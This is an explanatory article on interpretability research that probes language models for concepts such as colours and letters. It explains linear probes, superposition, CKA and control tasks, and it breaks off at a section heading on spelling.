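# Probing language models for human concepts: colours, letters, political and economic ideas

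## What it means to look for a concept inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next piece of it. Developers train the model on an enormous body of text, and the training adjusts tens of millions to hundreds of billions of numbers inside it. Whatever the model can do with colours, spelling or politics comes from those numbers, not from rules that someone wrote. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out what these numbers do.

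Much of the research on what happens inside language models starts with a concept people already have a name for, such as the colour red, the letter S, conservatism or inflation. Researchers then look for something inside the model that corresponds to it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) calls this concept-based interpretability and contrasts it with reverse engineering, in which researchers first divide the network into parts and then try to describe what each part does. Both approaches lead to claims that a particular part of the model corresponds to a particular human concept.

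*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) defines a concept as a human-understandable description of a pattern that a model has learned to represent. Its examples include words starting with "anti-" and financial terms. This definition assumes that the model has learned the pattern, which is usually in doubt. A person can have a clear idea of inflation even if no part of the model corresponds to it, so it is safer to use "concept" for the human idea and then investigate whether the model represents it.

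### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that handles text as a row of tokens. A token is often a whole word and often only part of one. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers and keeps 768 numbers for each token. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the update that each layer makes to it:

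new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

A layer can only add to the vector, so it can cancel something already there only by adding the opposite.

The attention output comes from several attention heads running in parallel. For a given token, each head computes how much weight to give that token and each earlier one, then combines information from them in those proportions. In "the cherry was ripe and its skin was", a head can carry information about "cherry" to the last word. The feed-forward block then processes each token's vector separately. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes the residual stream as the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions, which makes it a natural place to take measurements.

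Neurons are part of the feed-forward block. The block multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, typically producing four times as many numbers, and applies a nonlinear function to each. It then multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original size. Each number in the wide middle stage is the activation of one neuron, and Feldhus and Kopf count a neuron as having fired when that number is positive. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each layer. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for every entry in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

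The entries of a language model's matrices are called parameters. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same whatever text the model reads. Activations are the numbers the model computes from its parameters and a particular text, and they differ at every token. Researchers mostly look for concepts in the activations.

### A concept as a direction

The simplest tool for that search is the linear probe. A researcher collects texts, labels each one for the concept (this word names something red, this one does not), runs them through the model without changing it, and saves the activation vector h for each. Then the researcher fits a small predictor to guess the label from the vector:

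score = w·h + b

Here w is a list of weights, as long as h, and b is a number that moves the threshold. We compute w·h by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A positive score counts as "red". The list w defines a direction in the space of activations, and the score rises as h moves along it. A concept direction is a direction along which a human concept is supposed to vary in this way.

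Suppose the residual stream had three numbers instead of 768, and the fitting produced w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −1. If the model computes h = (1.5, 0.5, 2) for "cherry", the score is 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 2.5, so the probe classifies it as red. If h = (0.2, 1, 0.4) for "cucumber", the score is 0.4 − 1 + 0.2 − 1 = −1.4, so the probe classifies it as not red.

A weighted sum can recover information about redness only if the network stores it in a suitable form. The linear representation hypothesis is that networks generally do, because they represent features of the input as directions in activation space. Most papers now take the hypothesis from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). If it is right, an activation vector is a sum, x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, in which each W is the fixed direction of one feature and each x is how strongly that feature is present.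 *Toy Models of Superposition* argues for this mainly on the grounds that a neuron begins by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, which is the same operation as w·h, so the next layer can pick out a linearly stored feature in one step. A feature stored in any other way would need more layers to recover. The hypothesis requires only the step from features to vector to be linear, so the features themselves may depend on the text in very complicated ways.

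In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) separate a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are linear directions, from a weak one, that some are. The strong version looks false, because days of the week lie around a circle in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, and other studies found numbers arranged along a spiral. Many examples support the weak version, including sentiment, the latitude of places and political perspective, but it is nearly impossible to refute, because finding a feature that isn't linear doesn't rule out others that are. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to specify a single feature, the model, the location inside it and the set of texts used.

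In one case from their survey, researchers trained linear probes on a small transformer that had learned from records of the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone were right 62 to 75% of the time. Probes for whether the stone belonged to the player to move or to the opponent reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. Both sets of probes used the same boards and network, and only the labels differed. A failed probe may therefore mean that the researcher tested for the wrong concept, which is a standing worry for any idea that people can define in several ways.

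No one knows why some features are linear and others are not, either. One study in the survey found that relations such as country to capital were linear when the pairs often appeared together in the training text, while relations with rarer pairs, such as company to chief executive, were not. The mathematical arguments for linearity cover only the last layer, but experiments mostly find the clearest directions in the middle layers.

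### More concepts than dimensions

A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, and people have names for far more things than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues give two reasons this could work. The number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and most features are absent from most texts, so two overlapping features seldom interfere with each other.

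*Toy Models of Superposition* tested whether very small networks can represent more features than they have dimensions. Each network had to compress five made-up features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon, but the features then interfered with each other. Neighbours in a regular pentagon are 72° apart, so with directions of length one, a feature that is fully present also registers as about 0.31 on each neighbour (the cosine of 72°) and as −0.81 on the other two features. The network passes its outputs through a function that turns negative numbers into zero, which removes the −0.81.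 The 0.31 remains as noise unless the network filters it out.

Superposition would explain why a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, since with more features than neurons, some neurons must take part in more than one feature. But the same mixed responses could arise with no more features than neurons, if the features were at right angles to one another but did not line up with individual neurons. Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from their toy results, and in 2025 Sharkey and colleagues still left open whether the hypothesis is true or merely useful. It has been useful in motivating sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to separate the overlapping directions.

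Elhage and colleagues also point out that the individual numbers in the residual stream have no special status. One could mix them by any invertible linear transformation, undo the mixing in the weights that read them, and have a model that behaves identically. Researchers therefore look for directions in the residual stream, since there is no reason to expect its 412th number, for example, to mean anything. Neurons are different because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, which makes features somewhat more likely to line up with single neurons. It is therefore at least sensible to ask what one neuron responds to.

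### Reading, matching and using

One can test whether a probe or neuron detects words beginning with S by measuring its precision and recall. Precision is the share of its firings that are correct, and recall is the share of S words it fires on. If 100 of 1,000 test words begin with S, and the detector fires on 80 words, 60 of them correctly, its precision is 60 out of 80, or 75%, and its recall is 60 out of 100, or 60%. Accuracy would be misleading here because a detector that never fired would still be right on 900 of the 1,000 words. Both precision and recall are needed because a detector can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a neuron that fires only on "Saturday" has perfect precision for the letter S but hardly any recall.

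These figures measure how well an activation matches a label, but not whether the activation affects the model's output. To test that, a researcher has to change the model's internals. Ablation removes a component or a direction and checks what changes in the output. In the three-number example, removing the part of the "cherry" vector that lies along w leaves roughly (0.17, 1.17, 1.67), for which w·h is zero and the probe's score is just b, or −1. If the model still called cherries red as readily as before, it would not have depended on that direction at that point. Steering adds a direction instead. Adding 0.75 times w to the "cucumber" vector raises its score from −1.4 to about 2.5, and the researcher then checks whether the model starts to describe cucumbers as red.

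The example steers along the probe's own weights, which is convenient but not always right. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a probe and a steering vector are different kinds of object, though both are stored as lists of the same length. Suppose we recorded the first of the three numbers in units a tenth the size, so that 1.5 became 15. The probe's first weight would have to shrink from 2 to 0.2 to give the same score, while a push of 1 along that number would have to grow to 10 to have the same effect. The best direction for detecting a concept therefore need not be the best one for changing it. Many researchers instead compute the steering vector by subtracting the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it.

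Studies of concepts in language models are thus answering one or more of three questions, and it pays to keep track of which:

- Can the concept be read from the activations? A probe that does well on texts it was not fitted to answers this.
- Is there one unit, such as a neuron or a sparse feature, that matches the concept? This takes precision and recall for that unit alone.
- Does the model use what the researcher found? Only an intervention, such as ablation or steering, bears on this directly.

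We can answer yes to one of these questions and still know little about the others. Sharkey and colleagues stress that a probe can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output, and they would treat its success only as a hypothesis about where to intervene. A concept can also be spread over twenty neurons, none of which matches it, and still strongly affect what the model writes. Removing a unit that matches a label almost perfectly can change nothing, because other parts of the model carry the same information. Lee and colleagues find that papers on linear representation often conflate the first and last questions.

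### Why these models, and why these concepts

Answering any of the three questions requires access to the activations, and the companies behind the leading commercial models do not publish the parameters needed to compute them. Large models are also hard to run. A model of 530 billion parameters takes about a terabyte of memory on specialised processors, according to Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) in *NNsight and NDIF*. They reviewed 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those since February 2023 studied models scoring below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing yields 25%. The usual subjects are GPT-2, EleutherAI's Pythia family (which starts at 70 million parameters), Google's Gemma-2-2B, and models of 7 to 9 billion parameters such as Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Studying the same few models lets researchers check one another's results.

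Nobody can assume that the results hold for the largest models. Lee and colleagues observe that evidence from one model does not guarantee anything about another with different training data or a different design. In 2024, Anthropic researchers isolated a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and made the model write about the bridge by turning the feature up. This is somewhat reassuring, but it covers only particular features. A direction for conservatism found in a 7-billion-parameter model cannot be assumed to exist in a bigger one until someone repeats the work there.

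Colours, letters, political positions and economic ideas make a good set of test cases because they differ in how firmly we can establish the right answer. For colour, vision scientists have asked people how alike different shades look and have built colour spaces in which distance roughly follows those judgements, so researchers can compare a model's distances with human ones pair by pair. Letters have exact answers, since a one-line program can check whether a word starts with S. If a detector gives a different result from the program, the detector is wrong. The test is harder than it sounds because the model receives tokens rather than individual letters.

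Political scientists place members of the United States Congress on a scale computed from their recorded votes. This gives researchers a measure of political position that was developed independently of language models, though how members vote is not quite the same as what they believe or how they talk. Economic ideas are harder to check against an outside measure. Statistics offices publish the rate of inflation, but not how much a given paragraph is about inflation or how strongly it favours higher interest rates. Two economists may label the same paragraph differently, and if a probe's output differs from one economist's label, the difference alone doesn't show which is wrong.

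## Colours: comparing a model's internal distances with human colour vision

In 1976 the International Commission on Illumination published CIELAB, a colour space designed so that the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look. Each colour has three coordinates: L for lightness, a for its position between green and red, and b for its position between blue and yellow. In its simplest version, the colour difference ΔE is the straight-line distance between two colours' points. Under controlled conditions, people can barely tell two colours apart when ΔE is about 2.3. Researchers often use corrected versions of the formula that follow human judgement more closely.

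A language model has no visual input, but it computes an activation vector for the words "dark green", and we can measure how far that vector lies from the one for "navy". The usual measure is cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between the vectors. We can then test whether colours that look alike to people also have vectors that lie close together. Unlike a fitted probe, which can pick out whatever direction works best and ignore the rest of the vector, this comparison requires no fitting and uses the whole vector.

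### How to compare two sets of distances

This example uses four colours with invented CIELAB coordinates: red (50, 70, 50), orange (70, 40, 70), green (50, −60, 40) and blue (40, 30, −80). Red and orange differ by 20, 30 and 20 on the three axes, so their distance is √(400 + 900 + 400), or about 41. The table gives the distances for all six pairs, along with invented cosine distances for a model.

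| Pair | CIELAB distance | Model distance |
|---|---|---|
| red–orange | 41 | 0.20 |
| orange–green | 106 | 0.35 |
| red–green | 130 | 0.25 |
| red–blue | 136 | 0.30 |
| green–blue | 150 | 0.22 |
| orange–blue | 153 | 0.45 |

The two columns have different units, so the simplest approach is to compare their order. Kendall's τ is based on whether, for every two rows, the same row has the larger distance in both columns. Six rows give 15 comparisons. The order matches in 10 and differs in 5, so τ = (10 − 5)/15 = 0.33. A τ of 1 means the same order throughout, 0 is what we would expect by chance, and −1 means the reverse order. All five mismatches involve green, which this imaginary model puts too close to blue and too far from orange. Spearman's correlation, which compares the ranks themselves, is 0.49.

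Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, also uses the sizes of the distances. We first turn each distance d into a similarity:

K = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

Here σ is the median distance in that column, so the units no longer matter. This gives two 4 × 4 tables of similarities, one for CIELAB and one for the model, with 1s down the diagonal because every colour is identical to itself. We then centre each table by subtracting its row and column averages from each entry and adding back the overall average. Finally, we compute

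CKA = ⟨K₁, K₂⟩ / (‖K₁‖ ‖K₂‖)

where ⟨K₁, K₂⟩ means multiplying the centred tables entry by entry and adding up the results, and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1.

In the example, CKA is 0.86, which looks far better than a τ of 0.33. But if we swap the labels "red" and "blue" in the model, τ drops to −0.73 while CKA is still 0.38. This happens because CKA counts the diagonal entries, where each colour is compared with itself and always matches. With four colours, these entries make up a quarter of the table, and their effect shrinks only gradually as the sample grows. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) cites work by Murphy and colleagues showing that CKA approaches its maximum when there are few samples and many dimensions. A CKA score therefore means little without the number of items used to compute it.

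### Colour words in older models

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues made this comparison for English colour words in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021). Their human data came from a study in which 51 people named each of 330 Munsell chips, a standard set of colour samples. They kept the 18 most common terms, including "red", "green", "maroon" and "lavender", and gave each term the average CIELAB position of the chips people had given that name.

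They then took vectors for the same 18 words from three language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. To keep the contexts identical across colours, they put each word into templates such as "the skirt is red" and "I have a red skirt", with many different objects, and averaged the vectors over 366 sentences per colour. At their best layers, BERT reached a τ of 0.24, ELECTRA 0.23 and RoBERTa 0.19. A τ of 0.24 means that 62% of the comparisons matched the human order, compared with 50% for guessing. The averages across layers were lower, at 0.14 to 0.19. When they shuffled the colour positions, the correlations were no longer statistically significant, so there is some real correspondence, though it is modest.

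Most of the match with human colour vision does not require a large language model. FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, scored 0.23. A table of how often each colour word occurs within three words of every other word scored 0.17. Among smaller versions of BERT, however, the best-layer score rose with model size, from 0.08 to 0.16.

Abdou and colleagues also fitted a linear map from the word vectors to CIELAB coordinates, and these scores look much stronger. They measured the share of variation in the coordinates that the map explained, then subtracted the share it explained when they had shuffled the coordinates. The result was 0.76 to 0.78 at the best layers, and about 0.7 even for the co-occurrence tables. However, the map's inputs also contained information from the naming data. The input for each chip was an average of the word vectors, weighted by how many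 people had used each word for that chip. A chip that most people called "blue" and a few called "turquoise" got a vector made mostly of "blue" with some "turquoise" mixed in. Those proportions carry a lot of information about the chip's colour, and 18 arbitrary vectors would preserve them just as well. Shuffling the coordinates breaks their link to the naming data as well as to the word vectors, so subtracting the shuffled score doesn't show how much the naming data contributed. The comparison of distances is therefore better evidence about the models.

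The match with CIELAB was closer for warm colours, such as yellow, orange and red, than for blues and greens. Earlier research across languages found that people communicate warm colours more efficiently, perhaps because the objects people care about tend to be warm-coloured while backgrounds tend to be cool. Abdou and colleagues suggest that text reflects this difference. They also found a worse match for colour words that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army", where the word doesn't describe how anything looks.

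### What people leave out of text

Text is also a poor record of colour because people rarely mention what everyone already knows. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, call this reporting bias and note that "green banana" is 332% more frequent than "yellow banana" in the Google Books collection. They asked crowd workers how often 521 common objects appear in each of 11 colours, then counted how often the books put a colour word before each object's name. A colour word came before 5.6% of mentions of objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, and 20.3% of mentions of objects that could be any colour, such as cars.

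Paik and colleagues then had GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT complete sentences such as "Most bananas are ...". Overall, the models' colour choices followed the frequencies in text more closely than people's ratings. Models that had also learned from images did better. The models were small by current standards. The experiment also tests whether models know which colours go with which objects, not how colours relate to one another, so a model could get the colour of bananas wrong and still place orange between red and yellow.

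The match between colours and text also weakens when people describe colours freely. *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idobro, 2023) uses 953,522 colours named by users of a website, with names such as "Toasted Banana Pudding" and "True Form of Sadness". The match was generally low for BERT, RoBERTa and T5, and it fell as the names became more subjective. Whether a name contained an ordinary colour word made little difference. For the largest BERT, the average regression score was 0.401 for names with a colour word and 0.381 for names without one.

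The same models did well when the researchers asked for comparisons instead. After several solved examples, a model had to fill in the missing word in "Rotten meat red is ... than Ripe red pepper" from a list of 81 comparatives such as "darker" and "lighter". The right word was often its first choice, even for very subjective colour names. So a model can have the information needed to compare two colours even when its vectors do not line up well with colour space.

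### Six newer models and ten languages

In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) examined every layer of much newer models: Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and PaliGemma2-3B, which also takes images. They used three datasets: 8,521 fairly plain descriptions in ten languages, such as "dark green"; 21,364 more creative names in six languages, such as "garden's darkest night"; and 122 Munsell chips. At each layer, they averaged the token vectors for each description and computed CKA between these averages and the colours' CIELAB coordinates.

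On the two sets of descriptions, the scores peaked between layers 0 and 6, then fell by about 80% by the last layer. The Munsell chips scored higher, and their scores fell less in the later layers. But that set was much smaller, and CKA tends to give small samples higher scores, so Loyola and colleagues repeated the test on random samples of 122 English descriptions. They reported these results for the five text-only models. The last two columns below come from a separate test, in which they split the English descriptions by whether they contained a basic colour word such as "red" or "blue".

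| Model | Peak CKA, 122 descriptions | Layer of peak | Last-layer CKA | Peak with a basic colour word | Peak without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.26 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.25 | 4.4 on average | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.24 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.07 |

Even at equal sample sizes, the scores fall by a third to two thirds towards the output, but the small samples seem to inflate the last-layer scores. In another test with up to 1,000 English descriptions, the last-layer scores were 0.02 to 0.10, at most about half those in the table. The peaks hardly changed, at 0.19 to 0.22, so the fall is probably steeper than in the table.

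Descriptions with a basic colour word, such as "bright red", match colour space far better than those without one, such as "dull teal". Their peak is about four times as high, though the Gemma-2-2B figures in those columns come from only 27 descriptions of each kind. The 2023 study found only a small difference, but the two studies used different models, descriptions and measures.

Loyola and colleagues also compared the models' colour distances across languages, again with CKA. The scores were 0.56 to 0.71 at layer 0 and 0.29 to 0.56 at the last layer. From this they conclude that the models learn a geometry of colour language that is partly shared between languages but only weakly related to perception. The claim about languages is reasonable, but the contrast with perception is harder to judge, because the cross-language scores compare two high-dimensional representations from the same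 model, while the perceptual scores compare such a representation with a three-dimensional space. Loyola and colleagues advise using CKA to compare layers, not as an absolute measure of how much perceptual structure a model has.

### What the peaks at layer 0 mean

Layer 0 is the token embedding, the fixed vector that the model looks up for each token before any attention head or feed-forward block runs. The layer 0 vector for "dark green" is the average of the vectors for its tokens. Loyola and colleagues describe a window of perceptual structure in early to intermediate layers, but in the English results, three of the five models in the table (Llama, Mistral and Qwen) score highest at layer 0, and their scores then decline. This fits the 2021 finding that fixed word vectors do about as well as a full language model.

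Some of this match may arise simply because colour names share words. "Dark green", "light green" and "pool green" have similar averaged vectors because they all contain "green", and the colours are also close together in CIELAB. A plain count of shared words would therefore show some alignment too. This would also explain why basic colour words help so much, since they are the most likely to recur. Loyola and colleagues report near-zero scores when they shuffle the colours, but shuffling also breaks the link between the word "green" and green colours, so it doesn't rule out this explanation. A test of whether the model relates different colour words would need to compare colours with no words in common and check, for example, that "orange" lies closer to "red" than to "blue".

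Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, avoided colour words by using hex codes, the six-character codes that specify colours on web pages. They gave four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters prompts such as "The description of the color given as #9B081A" and took the last token's vector at each layer. They compared the distances between these vectors with human similarity judgements instead of CIELAB. In Llama-3-8B, a circle much like the colour wheel appeared in the early-middle layers and then faded. The other models showed a similar rise and fall, with a brief late recovery in Qwen-3-4B.

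The match here is more interesting because it cannot come from shared colour words. Some of the rise was inevitable, though, because at layer 0 the last token's vector contains only the end of the code, and the model must run at least one attention layer before that vector can reflect the whole colour. Results generally depend heavily on the choice of vector. When Loyola and colleagues used the last token instead of the average, Mistral's peak dropped from 0.22 to 0.04, while Llama's rose from 0.21 to 0.24 and moved from layer 0 to layer 3.

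### A probe at 96.7% and an alignment of 0.2

In the 2026 multilingual study, Loyola and colleagues trained linear probes to classify colours as warm or cool from the models' activations. They defined warm and cool by a colour's angle around the centre of CIELAB's a–b plane, leaving out some purples. The best probe, at layer 6 of Mistral, was right 96.7% of the time. Llama reached 95.0% at layer 4 and Qwen 90.8% at layer 2.

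They argue that alignment predicts performance because probes do best at the layer where alignment peaks. Their results give this little support. Mistral's alignment on English descriptions peaks at layer 0, not layer 6. The main statistical evidence is a correlation of 0.70 between CKA and warm/cool accuracy across Llama's layers, with a p-value of 0.035, which implies about nine layers. But this is one of 120 correlations, covering four measures, five tasks and six combinations of model and dataset. Only 15 (12.5%) were significant, and chance alone would give about six at the usual 5% threshold. The average strength, ignoring sign, was 0.38. Alignment and performance may well be connected, but 0.70 is a poor guide to how strongly.

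*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) helps explain how a probe can be nearly perfect when the overall alignment is so weak. It covers linear CKA, a version that uses products of the vectors instead of the exponential formula above, and proves that this score equals a normalised average of how well the best linear readouts of two representations agree, taken over everything one might try to read out. A warm/cool probe tests only one of those readouts, so it can do well even when the average is low.

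Suppose a model's activations vary equally and independently along 75 directions. Three of these hold the CIELAB coordinates exactly, and the other 72 hold unrelated things such as the description's length, language and tone. A linear probe could then recover every coordinate perfectly, but the linear CKA between the activations and CIELAB would be only √(3/75), or 0.2. Linear CKA also gives more weight to directions with more variation, as *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) points out, so the score would be even lower if the colour directions varied less than the others. The same reasoning applies to the exponential version of CKA that Loyola and colleagues used, though the score would not be exactly the same.

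Low alignment thus shows that colour accounts for little of the overall pattern of distances, but the model may still have the structure of colour space. A probe score of 96.7% does not prove that it does, because telling warm from cool is easy. About 62% of the English descriptions contain a basic colour word, and a short list with "red" and "orange" on one side and "blue" and "green" on the other would sort most of those correctly. Loyola and colleagues do not report how well their probes do with randomly assigned labels, which would show how much a probe can memorise. They also did not ablate or steer anything, so their results cannot show whether the models use these directions when they write about colour.

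### Asking the model instead

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the similarity of pairs of colours from 0 to 1. The colours were 14 hues from a classic psychology experiment, written as hex codes, and each prompt included three human ratings as examples. GPT-4's average ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with people's. When the researchers used these ratings to draw a map with similar colours close together, the colours formed a colour wheel.

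A hex code gives the amounts of red, green and blue, so GPT-4 could have reached its ratings by arithmetic. But its ratings still had a correlation of 0.79 with people's when it was given colour names such as "azure" and "amber" instead of codes, so names alone were enough for most of the agreement. The correlation was 0.77 with images of the colours, and 0.53 with only lists of words that people associate with each colour. Marjieh and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to name the 330 Munsell chips in English and Russian. In Russian it separated light blue from dark blue, as Russian speakers do. In English it overused "turquoise", which was its main name for 46 chips, compared with 15 for English speakers.

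These answers show that colour information affects what the model writes, which distances between activations cannot establish, but they do not show how the model stores that information. GPT-4 may compute something like a colour wheel, or it may draw on the many texts that explain which colours are similar. The colour ratings had also already been published, so they may have been in its training data. Nobody outside OpenAI can inspect GPT-4's activations to check. But Marjieh and colleagues also ran the similarity test on Mistral-7B, whose alignment with CIELAB was weak in the 2026 study. Because Mistral-7B is an open model, researchers could compare its ratings directly with its internal distances. The two need not agree, since a model could give human-like ratings even if the distances between its colour vectors mostly reflect other things.

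A study of the night sky suggests that the prompt can affect the result. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) looked for the positions of 188 stars, constellations and other objects in seven open models of 32 to 235 billion parameters. Their prompts asked what lies near each object, as in "the closest constellation to X is". They reduced the activations to the eight directions with the most variation and fitted a linear map to the objects' true positions on a sphere, leaving out each object in turn and predicting its position. At the best layers of six of the seven models, the map explained 65–85% of the variation in position, with a typical error of 12° to 21°. Since the objects lie on a curved surface inside the model, no single direction captures their positions.

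When the prompts asked about other things, such as an object's age or who discovered it, the map of the sky almost disappeared from those eight directions. Most of the colour studies used bare descriptions or sentences unrelated to similarity, so they may have missed structure that a question about similar colours would have brought out. Even the clearest map of the sky was much less accurate than the models' written answers. The models that reason before answering placed most stars and other individual objects within 1° of their true positions when asked for coordinates. Berdnikov and Liokumovich leave open what the models use the map for, if anything.

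## Letters: training probes where the right answer is known

Before a language model processes any text, a program called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed list. The model uses the number to look up the token's embedding, the vector it starts from at layer 0, and never receives the letters. If "peace" were token 5,000, the model would receive only that number, which doesn't show that the word has five letters or starts with P. This is a large part of why language models have often failed to count the r's in "strawberry". A model can only learn about spelling in training, from how people use the tokens.

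Letters are convenient for researchers because a short program can label every token correctly. A poor probe score therefore can't be due to wrong labels, as it could be with colours or politics.

### Building a letter probe

Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, trained a separate probe for each letter of the alphabet. For Z, they took every token in a model's vocabulary made up only of English letters and labelled it by whether it contained a Z. Few tokens do, so they discarded most of the others at random to make the two groups the same size. They then trained the probe on the embeddings of about 80% of the remaining tokens and tested it on the rest.

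Kaushal and Mahowald kept all forms of a word on the same side of the split between training and test sets. A random split would often put "walk" in the training set and "walked" in the test set, and the probe could then get "walked" right just because its vector resembles the one for "walk".

Their probe was a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, a small network that passes the vector through at least one layer of neurons before producing a score. An MLP can detect patterns that no single direction captures. It is trained much like a linear probe. The weights start random, the probe computes a probability of "yes" for each training token, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct labels more probable.

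As a baseline, they trained the same kind of probe on random vectors, which contain nothing about spelling. They measured performance with F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A detector with 75% precision and 60% recall has an F1 of about 67%. Guessing scores about 50% on the balanced data. The reported average F1 was 93.7% for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and 48.4% for random vectors. GPT-2 scored 84.3%, and GloVe, an older method similar to FastText, scored 67.6%.

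The GPT-J average of 93.7% must be too high, because the scores for individual letters run from about 83% to 94%, with A, E, O and U all at 86% or below. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, concluded that the published averages are the scores for Z alone. When they ran a similar test on GPT-J over the whole alphabet, the probes were right 88.0% of the time.

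### Whether the probe found the property or learned it

A powerful enough probe can learn almost any set of labels, including ones that have nothing to do with what the model represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to identify the part of speech of each word from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 non-transformer language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

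| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP's 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo, since the same probe gets 92.8% on nonsense labels. Even the linear probe memorised a good deal. Judging layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on memorised words because that layer makes individual words easier to identify.

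The method is still in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, presents it as a way to check probes. But *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so a probe does best by simply memorising each word's tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how few bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations.

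Selectivity also adds nothing to the ordinary score when a letter probe is tested only on new tokens. Hewitt and Liang note that a probe can do well on a control task only for words it has seen in training. Each token has just one embedding, so if all the test tokens are new, every probe will be at chance on the control task, however much it can memorise. Testing on new tokens already stops memorisation from raising the result, but the probe can still use other information in the embedding that tends to go with the letter.

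### Longer tokens contain more letters

A nine-letter token is much more likely to contain an E than a three-letter one. Suppose a vocabulary has 2,000 tokens, split by length as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Contains E | No E |
|---|---|---|
| Three letters | 250 | 750 |
| Nine letters | 750 | 250 |

The data are balanced, with 1,000 tokens in each column. A probe that uses only a token's length and answers "yes" for every long token gets 1,500 out of 2,000 right, or 75%. If we shuffle the labels or use random vectors, the score drops to about 50%, so 25 percentage points of the probe's accuracy seem to come from information about E. To remove the effect of length, we can keep 250 tokens from each of the four cells. The same probe then gets 500 out of 1,000 right, which is no better than guessing.

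Embeddings contain information about token length. The post *Mech Interp Puzzle 2* describes a direction for the number of characters in a token. Sato and Sasano therefore tested several models with and without matching the lengths. Matching reduced accuracy from 88.0% to 84.0% for GPT-J, from 79.4% to 75.5% for GPT-2 and from 69.1% to 67.1% for BERT. The earlier scores were somewhat inflated, but most of the letter information in GPT-J's embeddings remains after matching.

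Researchers can control for other known confounds in the same way. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will help it reach the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting their position. One of the paper's controls shuffles labels only among activations at the same position, and all 50 main probes beat it.

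### Where the knowledge of spelling comes from

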